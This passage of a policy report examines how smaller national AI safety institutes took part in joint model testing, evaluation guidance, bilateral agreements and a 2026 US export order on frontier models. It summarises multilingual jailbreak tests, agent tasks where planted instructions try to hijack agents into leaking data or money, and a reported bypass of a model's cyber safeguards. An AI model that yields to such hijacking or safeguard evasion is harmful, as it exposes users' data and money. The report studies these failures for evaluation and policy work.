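| Other participants | Other members gave input | Australia, Canada, EU, France, Kenya, South Korea; US in the cybersecurity analysis | Australia, Canada, European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea |
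| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B); only Mistral Large for cybersecurity | Two unnamed models as agents and two as graders; two more for cybersecurity |
| Languages | 14, in one of three tests | Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu | English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin, Telugu |
| Tasks | School mathematics, reading comprehension, multilingual questions | Requests involving privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks; hacking tasks | 156 agent tasks per language; 119 hacking challenges |

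The pilot used easy tests because it was meant to check whether separate teams would get the same result from the same model. At first, Singapore's team scored Llama at 89.9 per cent on school mathematics, compared with 94.8 per cent for the British team and 96.4 per cent for the Americans, although the Singaporeans and Americans had given the model the same eight worked examples. The teams shared their code and transcripts and traced the differences to their limits on answer length and their methods of extracting the final answer from the text. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2 per cent.

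The reading test produced a wider gap, which came from differences in method rather than a mistake. The model scored 82.7 out of 100 in the American team's test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in the British team's. The Americans had told the model to reason step by step and had spent longer refining their instructions. A nine-point difference could easily reverse the ranking of two similar models, so a small institute cannot safely compare its score with a British or American one unless it knows how the other team ran the test.

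For the February 2025 exercise, members translated more than 6,000 prompts. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results. Singapore's staff ran the prompts in all ten languages and had another model judge whether each answer was acceptable. Experts in each language then judged the answers again. By the human judgments, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1 per cent of the time on average and the other 73.7 per cent. Results in most other languages were slightly worse than in English. Resistance to jailbreaks was the weakest area, with acceptable answers falling to about half in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili for at least one of the models. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in some other languages.

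The automated and human judges disagreed in 18.9 per cent of Japanese cases and 15 per cent of Telugu cases. Often the model gave a warning and then provided the harmful help anyway. One user asked about running a DNA test on a named man's hair. The automated judge accepted the answer because it contained a warning, while the human judge rejected it because its tone and detail encouraged the user to go ahead. An institute that relied on automated scoring to save money would miss some of these failures.

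The UK led the cybersecurity half of that exercise. Its staff ran 800 attempts at tasks from Cybench, a set of professional-level hacking challenges, and 130,000 attempts at questions from a French benchmark. Japan and South Korea supplied translations. The Network published methodological lessons from this work but no scores.

By July 2025 the network's members had moved on to testing AI agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of task in the part that Singapore led. In the first, the user openly asked for something harmful, such as a fake identity. The second tested whether a planted instruction could hijack the agent into sending away private data or money. In the third, the request was innocent but easy to handle unsafely, such as posting a list of messages that included a password.

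The larger, closed model passed 46 per cent of the tasks on average across the languages, and the smaller, open one passed 23 per cent. The best categories in the February exercise had reached about 99 per cent, but the comparison is loose because the models and tasks were different. A fail did not always mean harm, because an agent also failed if it refused an innocent request or could not operate its tools. In English, about 30 per cent of innocent tasks ended in such execution failures. The figures are therefore evidence that agents were unreliable, and weaker evidence of how often they were dangerous.

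In Canada's analysis of Farsi, agents that began a harmful task often completed it in English but only part of it in Farsi, because they could not get the translated tools to work. The Canadian team expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable in it. The Network also tested agents in Hindi, India's most widely spoken language, although India did not take part. Singapore's institute handled the Hindi tests and replaced a Kenyan mobile payment service in the tasks with an Indian one.

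Automated judges did worse on agents than they had on conversations. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* puts average disagreement with people at about 23 per cent for one judge and 28 per cent for the other.

In the cybersecurity part, teams from the UK, the EU and Australia ran two open models on Cybench and on Intercode, an easier set of 79 challenges. With the standard prompt, the models solved about 10 and 8 per cent of Cybench, and 68 and 57 per cent of Intercode. Doubling the amount of text a model could process and produce per attempt barely raised its success rate, and running more than five attempts per task did little to reduce the uncertainty. Faults in the test mattered more. The analysts found signs of a broken environment in 40 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 13 per cent of the other's. One task gave the wrong file name, which alone caused four of ten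 attempts to fail. The analysis also finds that Model E did worse as the randomness of its output increased, but the closing recommendations mistakenly attribute this to Model F.

Seah and colleagues list nine participating members and omit the US. No published explanation for the omission was found. CAISI had received its new mandate only six weeks before the results came out, so it may have withdrawn on instruction, but it may equally have lacked staff or had little to add. The US still had some involvement, as the testers used a version of Cybench that CAISI had written, and the US was represented at the accompanying meeting in Vancouver.

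The participant lists are also an imperfect guide to who took part. The US contributed analysis to the cybersecurity half of the February exercise, before its mandate changed. Yet Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) omits the US from the list for that exercise too. Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* refers to ten countries, one more than the published lists contain. The omission of the US is therefore too ambiguous to show that the change of mandate kept the Americans away.

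### The 2026 guidance on testing

The Network's main product since its renaming is a guide to automated evaluations, in which software or another model scores the answers. The members prepared for it in San Diego and published a list of agreed principles in February 2026. The full text, *Best Practice* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), appeared in July, when they met in Seoul. It is written for third-party evaluators, meaning outside organisations that test models for governments and businesses. They are expected to use existing tests, and the guide does not explain how to build new ones.

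Suppose a company in Melbourne has to tell a client which of two models is better at graduate-level science. Under the guidance, its staff would begin with the objective, writing down why they are testing, what they mean by skill in science and what they are leaving out. They would then look for a public test that measures this skill, read some of its questions and check that it is neither too easy nor too hard to separate the two models. They would also consider whether either model might have seen the answers in training.

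To make the results comparable, the company should score both models' answers by the same rules. It should also give them identical prompts if the client wants to know how they respond to one fixed prompt. If the client instead wants to know the most each model can do, the models may need different prompts, because a prompt that happens to suit only one of them would be unfair to the other.

Capability elicitation means getting a model to show its abilities. Testers adjust the wording of the prompt, the amount of reasoning the model does and other settings, and record each change and its effect. They risk tuning the model to the particular questions in the test, so the guidance advises dividing the questions into three groups: a handful for trying things out, 70 to 80 per cent for tuning, and 20 to 30 per cent for the final score. With 200 questions, a company might use 4, 150 and 46. It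 should not look at the last group until it has finished tuning. These proportions are a rule of thumb, and a company with thousands of questions could tune on a smaller share.

The company should start with small runs to catch errors before it pays for a full one. It should keep complete logs of the model's inputs and outputs, and record the model's version, the firm hosting it, the code and all the settings. Staff then read a sample of the logs, especially the failures. They look for answers the model found online, outputs that mention being tested, and signs that the host was running a degraded copy of the model. If a model did the scoring, they compare its scores with human judgements on a representative sample. The joint exercises had revealed several of these problems, including lenient automated judges and faulty test environments.

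Much of the detail in the Network's guidance comes from an American document, NIST AI 800-2, which it cites about ten times. This is CAISI's draft on automated benchmark evaluations, released for public comment in early 2026. The guidance takes its principles for designing a test from the draft and refers readers to it for more on objectives, choice of tests, elicitation, scoring and code. The members' main addition is advice for third-party evaluators, particularly on elicitation. An Australian or Singaporean tester who follows the Network's guidance is therefore also largely following CAISI's, and the meaning of the references could change if CAISI revises the draft.

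### What a small member gained and lost

Governments that disagree about the dangers of AI can still agree on how to run a test. An Australian minister may think that models already deceive people, and CAISI may confine itself to demonstrable risks, but neither has a reason to object to holding back some test questions for the final score. The focus on measurement probably also made it easier for the US to stay in the Network. After Lutnick's attack on regulation in June 2025, American officials would have found it harder to justify membership of a body devoted to safety. US membership matters a good deal to Singapore and Australia because American companies make most of the leading models.

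A small institute can also lead on methods. The models in the February 2025 exercise were open, so Singapore did not have to ask a developer for early access. It needed organisation, software and people who knew the languages. The 2026 guidance recommends Singapore's Moonshot alongside Britain's Inspect and repeatedly refers readers to a testing guide from Singapore's IMDA. Singapore's institute also wrote one of the members' papers that accompanied the guidance. It went on to test AI agents for data leaks with South Korea's institute in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), which grew out of the July 2025 exercise. Singapore had led joint tests since November 2024, so the new focus protected a position it already held.

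Australia could take part through the network before it had an institute. Researchers from its national science agency, a university and private organisations worked on the 2025 exercises. By July 2026, the new Australian AISI could contribute to the guidance, according to *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

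The drawback is that the members have no common position on which risks matter. In San Diego, they and their guests from industry could not agree on whether evaluations should use risk models, which are accounts of how the thing being measured could lead to real harm. Without a risk model, a government may learn that an AI model scores 70 per cent on a chemistry test and still not know whether to worry. UK AISI has the experts to develop its own risk models, but a small institute may have to borrow them from a larger partner or do without.

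The guidance also leaves out most of the methods needed to assess frontier risks. It excludes uplift studies and attempts to break a model's safeguards, both central to assessing misuse risk. It also excludes tests of how a model tends to behave, which are central to assessing loss of control, and refers readers elsewhere for most of what is specific to agents. It does not cover how to interpret results, although shared interpretation was one of the Network's priorities in 2024. The members may cover some of these topics later, and after the Seoul meeting they planned to work on agents next.

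In February 2026 the Network's members agreed that evaluations should consider different languages and cultures, a point that Singapore's exercises had done much to establish, but none of the steps in the July guidance deals with it. Australia and Canada had led the Network's research agenda on synthetic content, but the topic does not appear in the December announcement or in UK AISI's two accounts of the Network's work in 2026.

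These losses are smaller than the change of name implies, because the Network had never agreed on a ranking of risks. Under its old name, it tested Llama on school mathematics and warned readers not to treat the results as findings about safety. Singapore and Australia mainly lost a mission statement that either could have cited in 2024 to argue for joint work on loss of control. The December announcement contains nothing comparable, and a member that wanted such work would now have to persuade the others that it was a measurement problem.

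## Agreements between governments' institutes

Two governments can agree to study a risk together without persuading the rest of the Network. They usually do this through a memorandum of understanding (MoU), a written statement of intended cooperation that normally creates no legal duties. Singapore has had one with the UK since November 2024, and Australia signed one with Canada in March 2026 and another with the UK in May 2026.

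### What the Australia–Canada agreement permits

Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources has published the full text of the *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026), dated 5 March. The two countries' industry departments signed it on behalf of their institutes. They may exchange information about risks, tools and evaluations, coordinate their work on guidelines and standards, and lend each other staff. Joint research may cover the measurement of AI, synthetic content such as deepfakes, and ways to reduce "risks due to advanced AI systems". The text does not mention cyberattacks or weapons, but it includes methods of overseeing advanced systems, which could cover work on loss of control.

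All of this is optional, and clause 12.1 rules out any legally binding obligation. The firmest commitments are administrative. Each side was to name its contacts within 30 days, and together they were to write a workplan within 180 days. If the agreement took effect on 5 March, the plan was due by 1 September 2026, but the departments do not have to publish it. Each side pays its own costs and takes on no new spending. The two sides cannot take disputes to court, and either can leave with six months' notice.

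The MoU comes with no money and has no legal force, but it can still solve practical problems. An Australian tester who wants to try an unpublished Canadian test needs to know whom to ask, and the Canadians need some assurance that the questions will not leak. The MoU provides named contacts, and each side is expected to keep the other's material confidential, including anything said aloud. Either side should try to warn the other before disclosing something. Intellectual property needs a separate document, such as a licence or a non-disclosure agreement. Staff exchanges are probably harder to arrange than the text implies, because an institute that is still recruiting has few people to lend.

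### The limit on classified information

Clause 5.1 is the most important limit for frontier testing. It says the MoU "does not authorise" the sharing of classified, sensitive or protected information to which either government has given a security classification. Staff therefore cannot send a classified result under the MoU alone, but clause 5.3 allows the departments to make separate arrangements for exchanging information.

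Suppose Canadian testers find that a new model can take over a water plant's control system. They could share the general design of the test with their Australian colleagues, and also the score if it was unclassified. If the Canadian government classified the score and the steps of the attack, the Australians would have to get them another way or repeat the test. They could repeat it only if the developer gave them the model.

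Such cases are likely to become more common as testing moves closer to the national security agencies. In the US, CAISI runs TRAINS, a taskforce of experts from different agencies who work on the national security risks of AI models. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the defence department and the National Security Agency (NSA) among the taskforce's original members, and more than ten agencies were taking part by May 2026. The US institute set up the taskforce under its old name, so its ties to these agencies predate the change of mandate in June 2025.

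President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the security agencies a larger role. The Treasury, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency have 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models, and the NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The three agencies must consult several other bodies, including NIST, and may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order does not mention CAISI or the sharing of assessments with foreign governments.

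An allied institute may not be able to learn where that threshold lies or why a particular model crossed it. But the order covers only cyber abilities, and American testers still publish some of their work in that field. CAISI and UK AISI released their results on the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July, the month after the order. A partner in Canberra or Singapore is more likely to miss the details of the most serious findings than to miss the general methods.

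The same difficulty could arise with British results. Kyle said in Munich that findings about foreign and open models would go to allies and not to the public, but he did not explain how the UK would share them. If the findings are classified, an MoU with a clause like 5.1 would not be enough to share them.

### The two British agreements

Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and Australia's assistant minister, Andrew Charlton, were due to sign the UK–Australia agreement in Canberra on 25 May 2026. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* focuses mainly on cyberattacks. The two institutes would track how frontier AI could help attackers and strengthen defences. They would also share research findings, work on best practice for evaluations and possibly exchange staff.

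The Australian government described the same agreement differently. The *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists similar activities and adds support for the Network, but does not mention cyberattacks. The emphasis on cyber security may therefore come more from how British officials presented the agreement than from its terms. Neither account covers classified information, funding or legal force, and no full text was found.

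The title refers to "safety and security", which fits both institutes' names. Less than three months earlier, Australia had used "safety" alone in its agreement with Canada, whose institute had also kept "safety" in its name. Australia seems to have adapted its wording to its partner. British officials also had a reason unrelated to the renaming to stress cyberattacks, since UK AISI had just published research showing that models were quickly getting better at carrying them out.

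Kyle and Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital development minister, signed the UK–Singapore agreement on 6 November 2024, 100 days before Britain renamed its institute. *New Singapore-UK Agreement to Strengthen Global AI Safety and Governance* (Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, 2024) lists four areas of cooperation: safety research, international norms, information sharing and testing. The two governments also planned frameworks for sharing information and for intellectual property rights. The four areas do not include cyber security, on which the countries had signed a separate MoU in 2021.

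| | UK–Singapore | Australia–Canada | UK–Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 6 November 2024 | 5 March 2026 | 25 May 2026 |
| Subject in the title | Safety of AI | AI safety | AI safety and security |
| Joint research | Safer AI systems and risk management | Measurement, safeguards, oversight, synthetic content | Emerging risks, and ways to measure, test and manage them |
| Testing | Joint frameworks for the whole life cycle of a system | Joint tools and methods; compatible guidelines and standards | Shared best practice |
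| Cyberattacks | Not among the four areas | Not mentioned | Prominent in the British announcement, absent from the Australian one |
| Staff exchange | Not among the four areas | Yes | Yes, according to the British announcement |
| Classified information | Not covered in the announcement | Sharing not authorised | Not covered in either announcement |
| Funding and legal force | Not covered in the announcement | No funding; not binding | Not covered in either announcement |

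The activities that the agreements permit changed little between 2024 and 2026. The clearest difference is in which risk British officials chose to publicise. All four areas of the Singapore agreement still fit UK AISI's work, and there was no sign that either government had withdrawn from it or rewritten it. Australia gained a formal link with UK AISI only after the renaming, but this is more likely because Australia had no institute before 2026.

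### What the United States offers

In September and October 2025 the US signed Technology Prosperity Deals with the UK, Japan and South Korea. The deals cover subjects including quantum computing and space, and each names CAISI as the partner of the other country's AI institute.

The two governments signed the British deal on 18 September, and its full text is in the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*. The two institutes are to promote "secure AI innovation" by working on standards and metrology (the science of measurement), studying the abilities of the most advanced models and exchanging staff. The White House's accompanying summary, *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025), calls the partnership "refocused", a word that does not appear in the signed text.

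In the Cabinet Office of Japan's *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* (2025), dated 28 October, Japan and the United States agreed on "advancing and refocusing" the partnership between CAISI and Japan's institute. The institutes are to study advanced models and uses in particular sectors to encourage adoption. The South Korean deal has a similar provision, which the White House's *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* (2025) summarises as a new focus on metrology and standards. Digital Watch's *Alliance science pact lifts US–Korea cooperation on AI, quantum, 6G, and space* also lists safety standards among the plans, so the deal did not drop safety entirely.

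These provisions closely follow the mandate that Lutnick had given CAISI a few months before. The partners kept a formal relationship with the American institute, but the stated purpose of that relationship was now to promote innovation. The British and Japanese texts still allow joint work on frontier models because both include the study of advanced systems.

None of the three deals is legally binding, according to the British text and, for the other two, McKenzie's *US Signs Tech Deals with Japan and South Korea* (2025). The British deal also depends on trade policy, since it takes effect only alongside "substantive progress" on a wider economic agreement. It does not change existing agreements, however, and the two institutes worked together on Kimi K3 in 2026. The US and South Korea agreed in February 2026 to set up a working group to carry out their deal, according to Asia Business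 Daily (2026).

Searches found no equivalent agreement between CAISI and the institutes of Singapore, Australia or India, though the evidence for India is thinner. All three countries have instead joined Pax Silica, an American-led group concerned with the supply chains behind AI. Australia and Singapore were among the first to sign its declaration on 12 December 2025, according to *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025).

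India signed the Pax Silica Declaration at its AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, along with a joint statement with the US on an "AI Opportunity Partnership". India's foreign ministry saw both as a commitment to supply chains, critical minerals, trusted computing and innovation, according to News On AIR's *MEA calls Pax Silica Declaration and India-US AI Opportunity Partnership a milestone* (2026). IANS's *US, India bet big on AI, reject fear politics* reports that the two governments rejected what they called the "paralysis of fear" and promised to align their regulation. The American delegation came to the summit to promote AI exports and adoption and to argue against global governance of AI, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

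The US extended this offer to many more countries in June 2026, when 35 countries and regions signed a statement on the same theme, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Australia, India and Singapore were all members of Pax Silica by then, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). The joint statement covers regulation that favours innovation, energy, minerals, chips, data centres and joint exports. It does not mention CAISI, any other institute or governments testing models.

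CAISI's partnerships with Britain, Japan and South Korea are each one item in a much broader technology deal. A country without such a deal had no obvious agreement in which to include a partnership, so the lack of one does not show that CAISI turned the smaller institutes away. Australia also had no institute to name as a partner in the autumn of 2025. Singapore did have one, so its lack of a partnership is harder to explain.

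Singapore's closest ties with the US are in standards, and they are older than CAISI. In 2024 NIST and Singapore's IMDA were aligning their frameworks for managing AI risk and planned to do the same for generative AI, according to Singapore EDB, the country's economic development agency. TechNode Global reported that the two agencies had since completed a "crosswalk", which matches the parts of Singapore's testing framework with those of NIST's generative AI guidance. A company that has carried out Singapore's checks can use the crosswalk to see which American recommendations it has already met.

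The American National Standards Institute and Enterprise Singapore, the two countries' national standards bodies, signed a newer MoU on 12 June 2026, covering AI, quantum technology, biotechnology and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing). According to ANSI (2026), they will exchange experts, share catalogues of standards and try to develop "mutually supportive positions" in international standards bodies. That could help the US in the contest over standards that Lutnick assigned to CAISI. But neither CAISI nor the Singapore AISI is a party, and the agreement does not provide for testing models. For testing, IMDA instead signed an MoU with a company, Microsoft, on the same day, as The Straits Times' *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (2026) reported.

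### Whether the Five Eyes give Australia another channel

Australia shares intelligence with Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US through the Five Eyes partnership. Singapore and India are not members. If the most important findings about frontier models become classified, Australia might still receive them through its intelligence agencies.

Published documents show that the five countries exchange information on related subjects. On 22 June 2026 the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies issued a joint warning, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). They expected frontier models to transform attack and defence within months, and called their sharing of threat information critical to their collective security. Most of the document is advice to business leaders, such as installing security updates faster and replacing old systems. It does not mention AI institutes or model evaluations.

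Security ministers discussed topics closer to the institutes' work when they met in Sydney on 25 and 26 August. According to *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (Australian Department of Home Affairs, 2026), they considered which characteristics of an AI model might call for extra government scrutiny. This discussion could be useful to the Australian AISI, because deciding which characteristics are worrying is part of designing an evaluation. The ministers also shared lessons from tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through an imagined crisis. They committed to working with industry on "timely access to frontier models", but did not announce that any country had obtained it.

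Anything beyond this is inference. The NSA, whose cyber security director signed the June warning, also decides which models cross the classified American threshold. It could tell its Australian counterpart, the Australian Signals Directorate, which models had crossed it and why. No document was found showing that it has. Even if it did, the information would reach an intelligence agency first, and the Australian AISI would need cleared staff and permission to use it. Even with both, the institute could not publish the findings or pass them to Canada under their MoU.

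Membership also did not protect Australia when the US restricted access to models. On 12 June 2026 Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models for "any foreign national". *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British security think tank RUSI, points out that the episode showed that allies could lose access to a frontier model overnight. An ally may learn about a threat through intelligence channels but still be unable to test the model that poses it.

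Singapore has its own security channels, at least with Britain. Teo signed the AI agreement and a security cooperation agreement with the Home Office on the same day in 2024, according to *Signing of Memorandum of Understanding Between the United Kingdom Home Office* (2024), from Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs. The Home Office has since become the partner of UK AISI's criminal misuse team, so Singapore's police might learn of the team's findings through it, although no published evidence shows that they have. No comparable exchange about AI models was found between India and either Britain or the US.

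## Access to the most advanced models

Small institutes depend on developers' goodwill for access to models, but developers do not always make the final decision. In June 2026 the US government overruled Anthropic and cut off every foreign user of two leading models, including those in allied countries.

### Four kinds of access

Public use is the access any customer has through a website or a programming interface. Early access for defenders lets selected organisations use a restricted model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. Testing before release gives outside evaluators, such as UK AISI's staff, access to a model that the public cannot yet use. Deeper technical access adds things no customer gets, such as a version of the model without safeguards or help from the developer's engineers.

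The differences matter a good deal for testing. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, both released in June 2026, share the same underlying model, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable, the public version, has classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. An older model, Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests instead. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and only selected partners received it. If a tester in Singapore with an ordinary subscription asks Fable to break into a practice network, the tester will mostly measure the classifiers or Opus 4.8, and will learn little about how dangerous the underlying model is.

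Defenders received an earlier version, Mythos Preview, through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important software. The programme began in April with about 50 partners, who found more than 10,000 serious flaws. On 2 June Anthropic extended it to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyber-intelligence agency, welcomed the inclusion of the Australian government and Australian companies, according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. Anthropic did not name the other new countries, so it is unclear whether Singapore or India was among them.

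In May, Tan Kiat How, a minister in Singapore's digital development ministry, said the government did not have access to Mythos and was working with partners that did, Tech Wire Asia reported. Tan did not know of any local bank that had access either.

| Kind of access | Singapore AISI | IndiaAI Safety Institute | Australian AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public use | Yes, like any customer | Yes, like any customer | Yes, like any customer |
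| Early access for defenders | None documented; the government had no access to Mythos in May 2026 | Unclear | Documented for security agencies from June 2026, not for the institute |
| Testing before release | None documented; a company agreed in October 2026 to exchanges on evaluation | Unclear | None documented; Anthropic has announced joint evaluations |
| Deeper technical access | None documented | Unclear | None documented |

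By contrast, UK AISI and the US government worked with Anthropic to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). CAISI also has deeper technical access through its agreements with developers.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. On 12 June, it received a letter from the US Commerce Department, signed by Howard Lutnick, ordering it to suspend access for all foreign nationals. The order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The government did not publish the letter, but a US official confirmed that the department had sent it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts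 Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

The law firm Mayer Brown set out the legal basis in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, by which the department tells a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The letter relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It also relied on export regulations that allow the department to require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries of concern, which include China and Russia.

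The order was new in both what it restricted and how many people it covered. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised that using software remotely, without receiving its code, was not an export. Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department lacked that power. Mayer Brown also found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person in the world. Australians and Singaporeans had lost access partly under a rule about countries such as China and Russia. One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

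Allies received no special treatment at first. ASPI's *US export control on Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), a digest from an Australian think tank, cites a report that the US administration did not intend to exempt G7 members. The British government denied asking for an exemption. G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" arrangement for allied access, but Australia, India and Singapore are not in the G7. No exemption was found for any foreign AI safety institute, including UK AISI, which had helped to test Fable.

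Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that on 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". These were US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The exemption covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's, but no foreign government.

The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Fable became available worldwide again on 1 July. Only the American organisations regained access to Mythos, and Anthropic said it was coordinating with the US government on access for others, including partners abroad. Information Age reported that Lutnick had reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement and that Australian agencies had not yet regained access to Mythos. Information Age's *'Matter of urgency'* (2026) reports that ASD's head,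 Abigail Bradshaw, told a parliamentary inquiry on 18 September that the agency had "the most advanced frontier models available", so Australian agencies had probably regained access to Mythos by then.

CAISI helped end the restrictions, but no published evidence shows that it helped impose them. Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique that had worried officials, and CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that account is accurate, the government's own testers gave little support to the case for the order.

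### Why the government intervened

The immediate cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The White House adviser David Sacks said that the method could expose Mythos-level cyber abilities, and that before resorting to an order, officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

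Anthropic disagreed about the danger, having found that every model it tried, including its much less capable Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also noted that the abilities described in Amazon's report were not cutting-edge. Officials may therefore have overestimated the risk, but they were concerned about hacking.

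The order did not follow from the 2025 change in the US institute's mandate. None of the six tasks Lutnick gave CAISI includes controlling exports, and the law behind the order dates from 2018. Lutnick used national security powers to take a product off the market a year after he had announced the change with a complaint about regulation under the guise of national security. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* contrasts the order with the administration's earlier "hands off" approach. In May 2025, the Commerce Department had announced that it would rescind a Biden administration rule on AI exports.

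Politics is another possible cause. Anthropic had been in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models, and the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk, so some people suspected that the government was singling it out. However, OpenAI also limited the release of its new model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners at the administration's request, which suggests a wider concern about cyber capabilities. The dispute may still help to explain why Anthropic received an order and OpenAI a request.

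### How the three countries responded

In Singapore, the member of parliament Kenneth Tiong asked whether the country needed continued access to frontier AI, how the government would secure it against further US restrictions and, if it was not needed, what lag behind the frontier would be acceptable. In a written reply on 7 July, the digital development ministry said frontier models were helpful for specific purposes such as advanced research and cybersecurity, but these were a small proportion of demand, and capable models were already available for most other uses (MDDI, 2026). The ministry expected export controls and geopolitics to keep shaping access and thought Singapore should "be realistic". It said it would keep a range of models available through partnerships with several providers.

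This policy is sensible for a bank or a government office, which can switch to another model, but it is less helpful to the Singapore AISI. Testing last year's model cannot show whether the newest one can attack a power grid, so the institute's needs fall within the small proportion that the ministry expected to be hard to secure. The ministry did not mention safety testing as a use of frontier models or give a figure for an acceptable lag.

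Roy Ka-Wei Lee, a computer scientist at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, had argued for a similar policy two weeks earlier. *Is Singapore ready for an AI outage?* (Lee, 2026) proposed having a fallback model ready for every important service and supporting regional open models such as SEA-LION, which Singapore developed for South-East Asian languages. Lee also wanted foreign companies to train local safety evaluators in return for using Singapore as a test bed.

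By October the government was asking companies for more than continued service. The security minister, K Shanmugam, said that Singapore and several other countries had asked frontier AI firms for greater transparency and cooperation on future threats, according to AsiaOne's *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning* (2026).

Australian officials were more inclined to see the order as a strategic problem. ASD at first said only that it was working with the US and other partners on the implications of frontier models. The defence minister, Richard Marles, then said that Australia should "build some agency" in AI. The United States Studies Centre, an Australian research body, argued that building a frontier model would cost too much and that Australia should first try to influence how the US shares models with its allies.

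At the inquiry in September, Bradshaw said that ASD's access depended entirely on a digital connection with the United States, and suggested hosting models in Australia. The defence department's chief AI officer, Chris Crozier, said that the armed forces could not rely on offshore technology when "someone can have a bad day and turn it off". Local hosting would protect Australia against a broken connection but might not protect it against another order, because the June letter also required a licence for re-exports and for transfers within a country.

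According to ASPI, the order revived a debate in India about dependence on foreign AI providers and the need for domestic capabilities. India was already funding computing capacity and model development through the IndiaAI Mission, so the order strengthened an existing argument for that spending.

### What Australia and Anthropic agreed

Australia had signed an MoU with Anthropic on 1 April 2026, ten weeks before the order. Its one clause on the Australian AISI provides for "technical exchanges and collaborations" with the AISI and other safety and security institutions, to promote a shared understanding of AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks (Australian Government, 2026). Another clause covers safety research with universities. Most of the rest concerns economic data, energy, data centres, start-ups and the use of AI in the public service. The MoU has no legal effect.

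In its announcement, Anthropic described work with the institute as central to the MoU and said that it would share findings on emerging capabilities and risks and "participate in joint safety and security evaluations". It compared this with its arrangements in the US, the UK and Japan, where governments have had early access. The signed text does not mention evaluations or early access. The term "collaborations" could include both, but it does not oblige Anthropic to supply a model or to let the institute publish what it finds.

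A briefing for ministers, which the Department of Industry, Science and Resources released under freedom of information law, supports the narrower reading. Officials described the MoU as a "head agreement", with detailed collaboration on subjects such as safety "possibly negotiated" later. Their first listed aim for the meeting with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was to encourage investment. In March the department had also sent Anthropic a draft confidentiality deed, but the released documents do not show whether it was meant to protect unpublished test results or only the negotiations. No later agreement on joint testing was found.

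Early events were consistent with a modest agreement. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview six days after the signing, but Australian agencies had to wait until June for access. When ASD advised Australian organisations about the model on 30 April, it relied on UK AISI's assessment, which ASD (2026) called the first independent one.

### Singapore's agreements, and an Indian comparison

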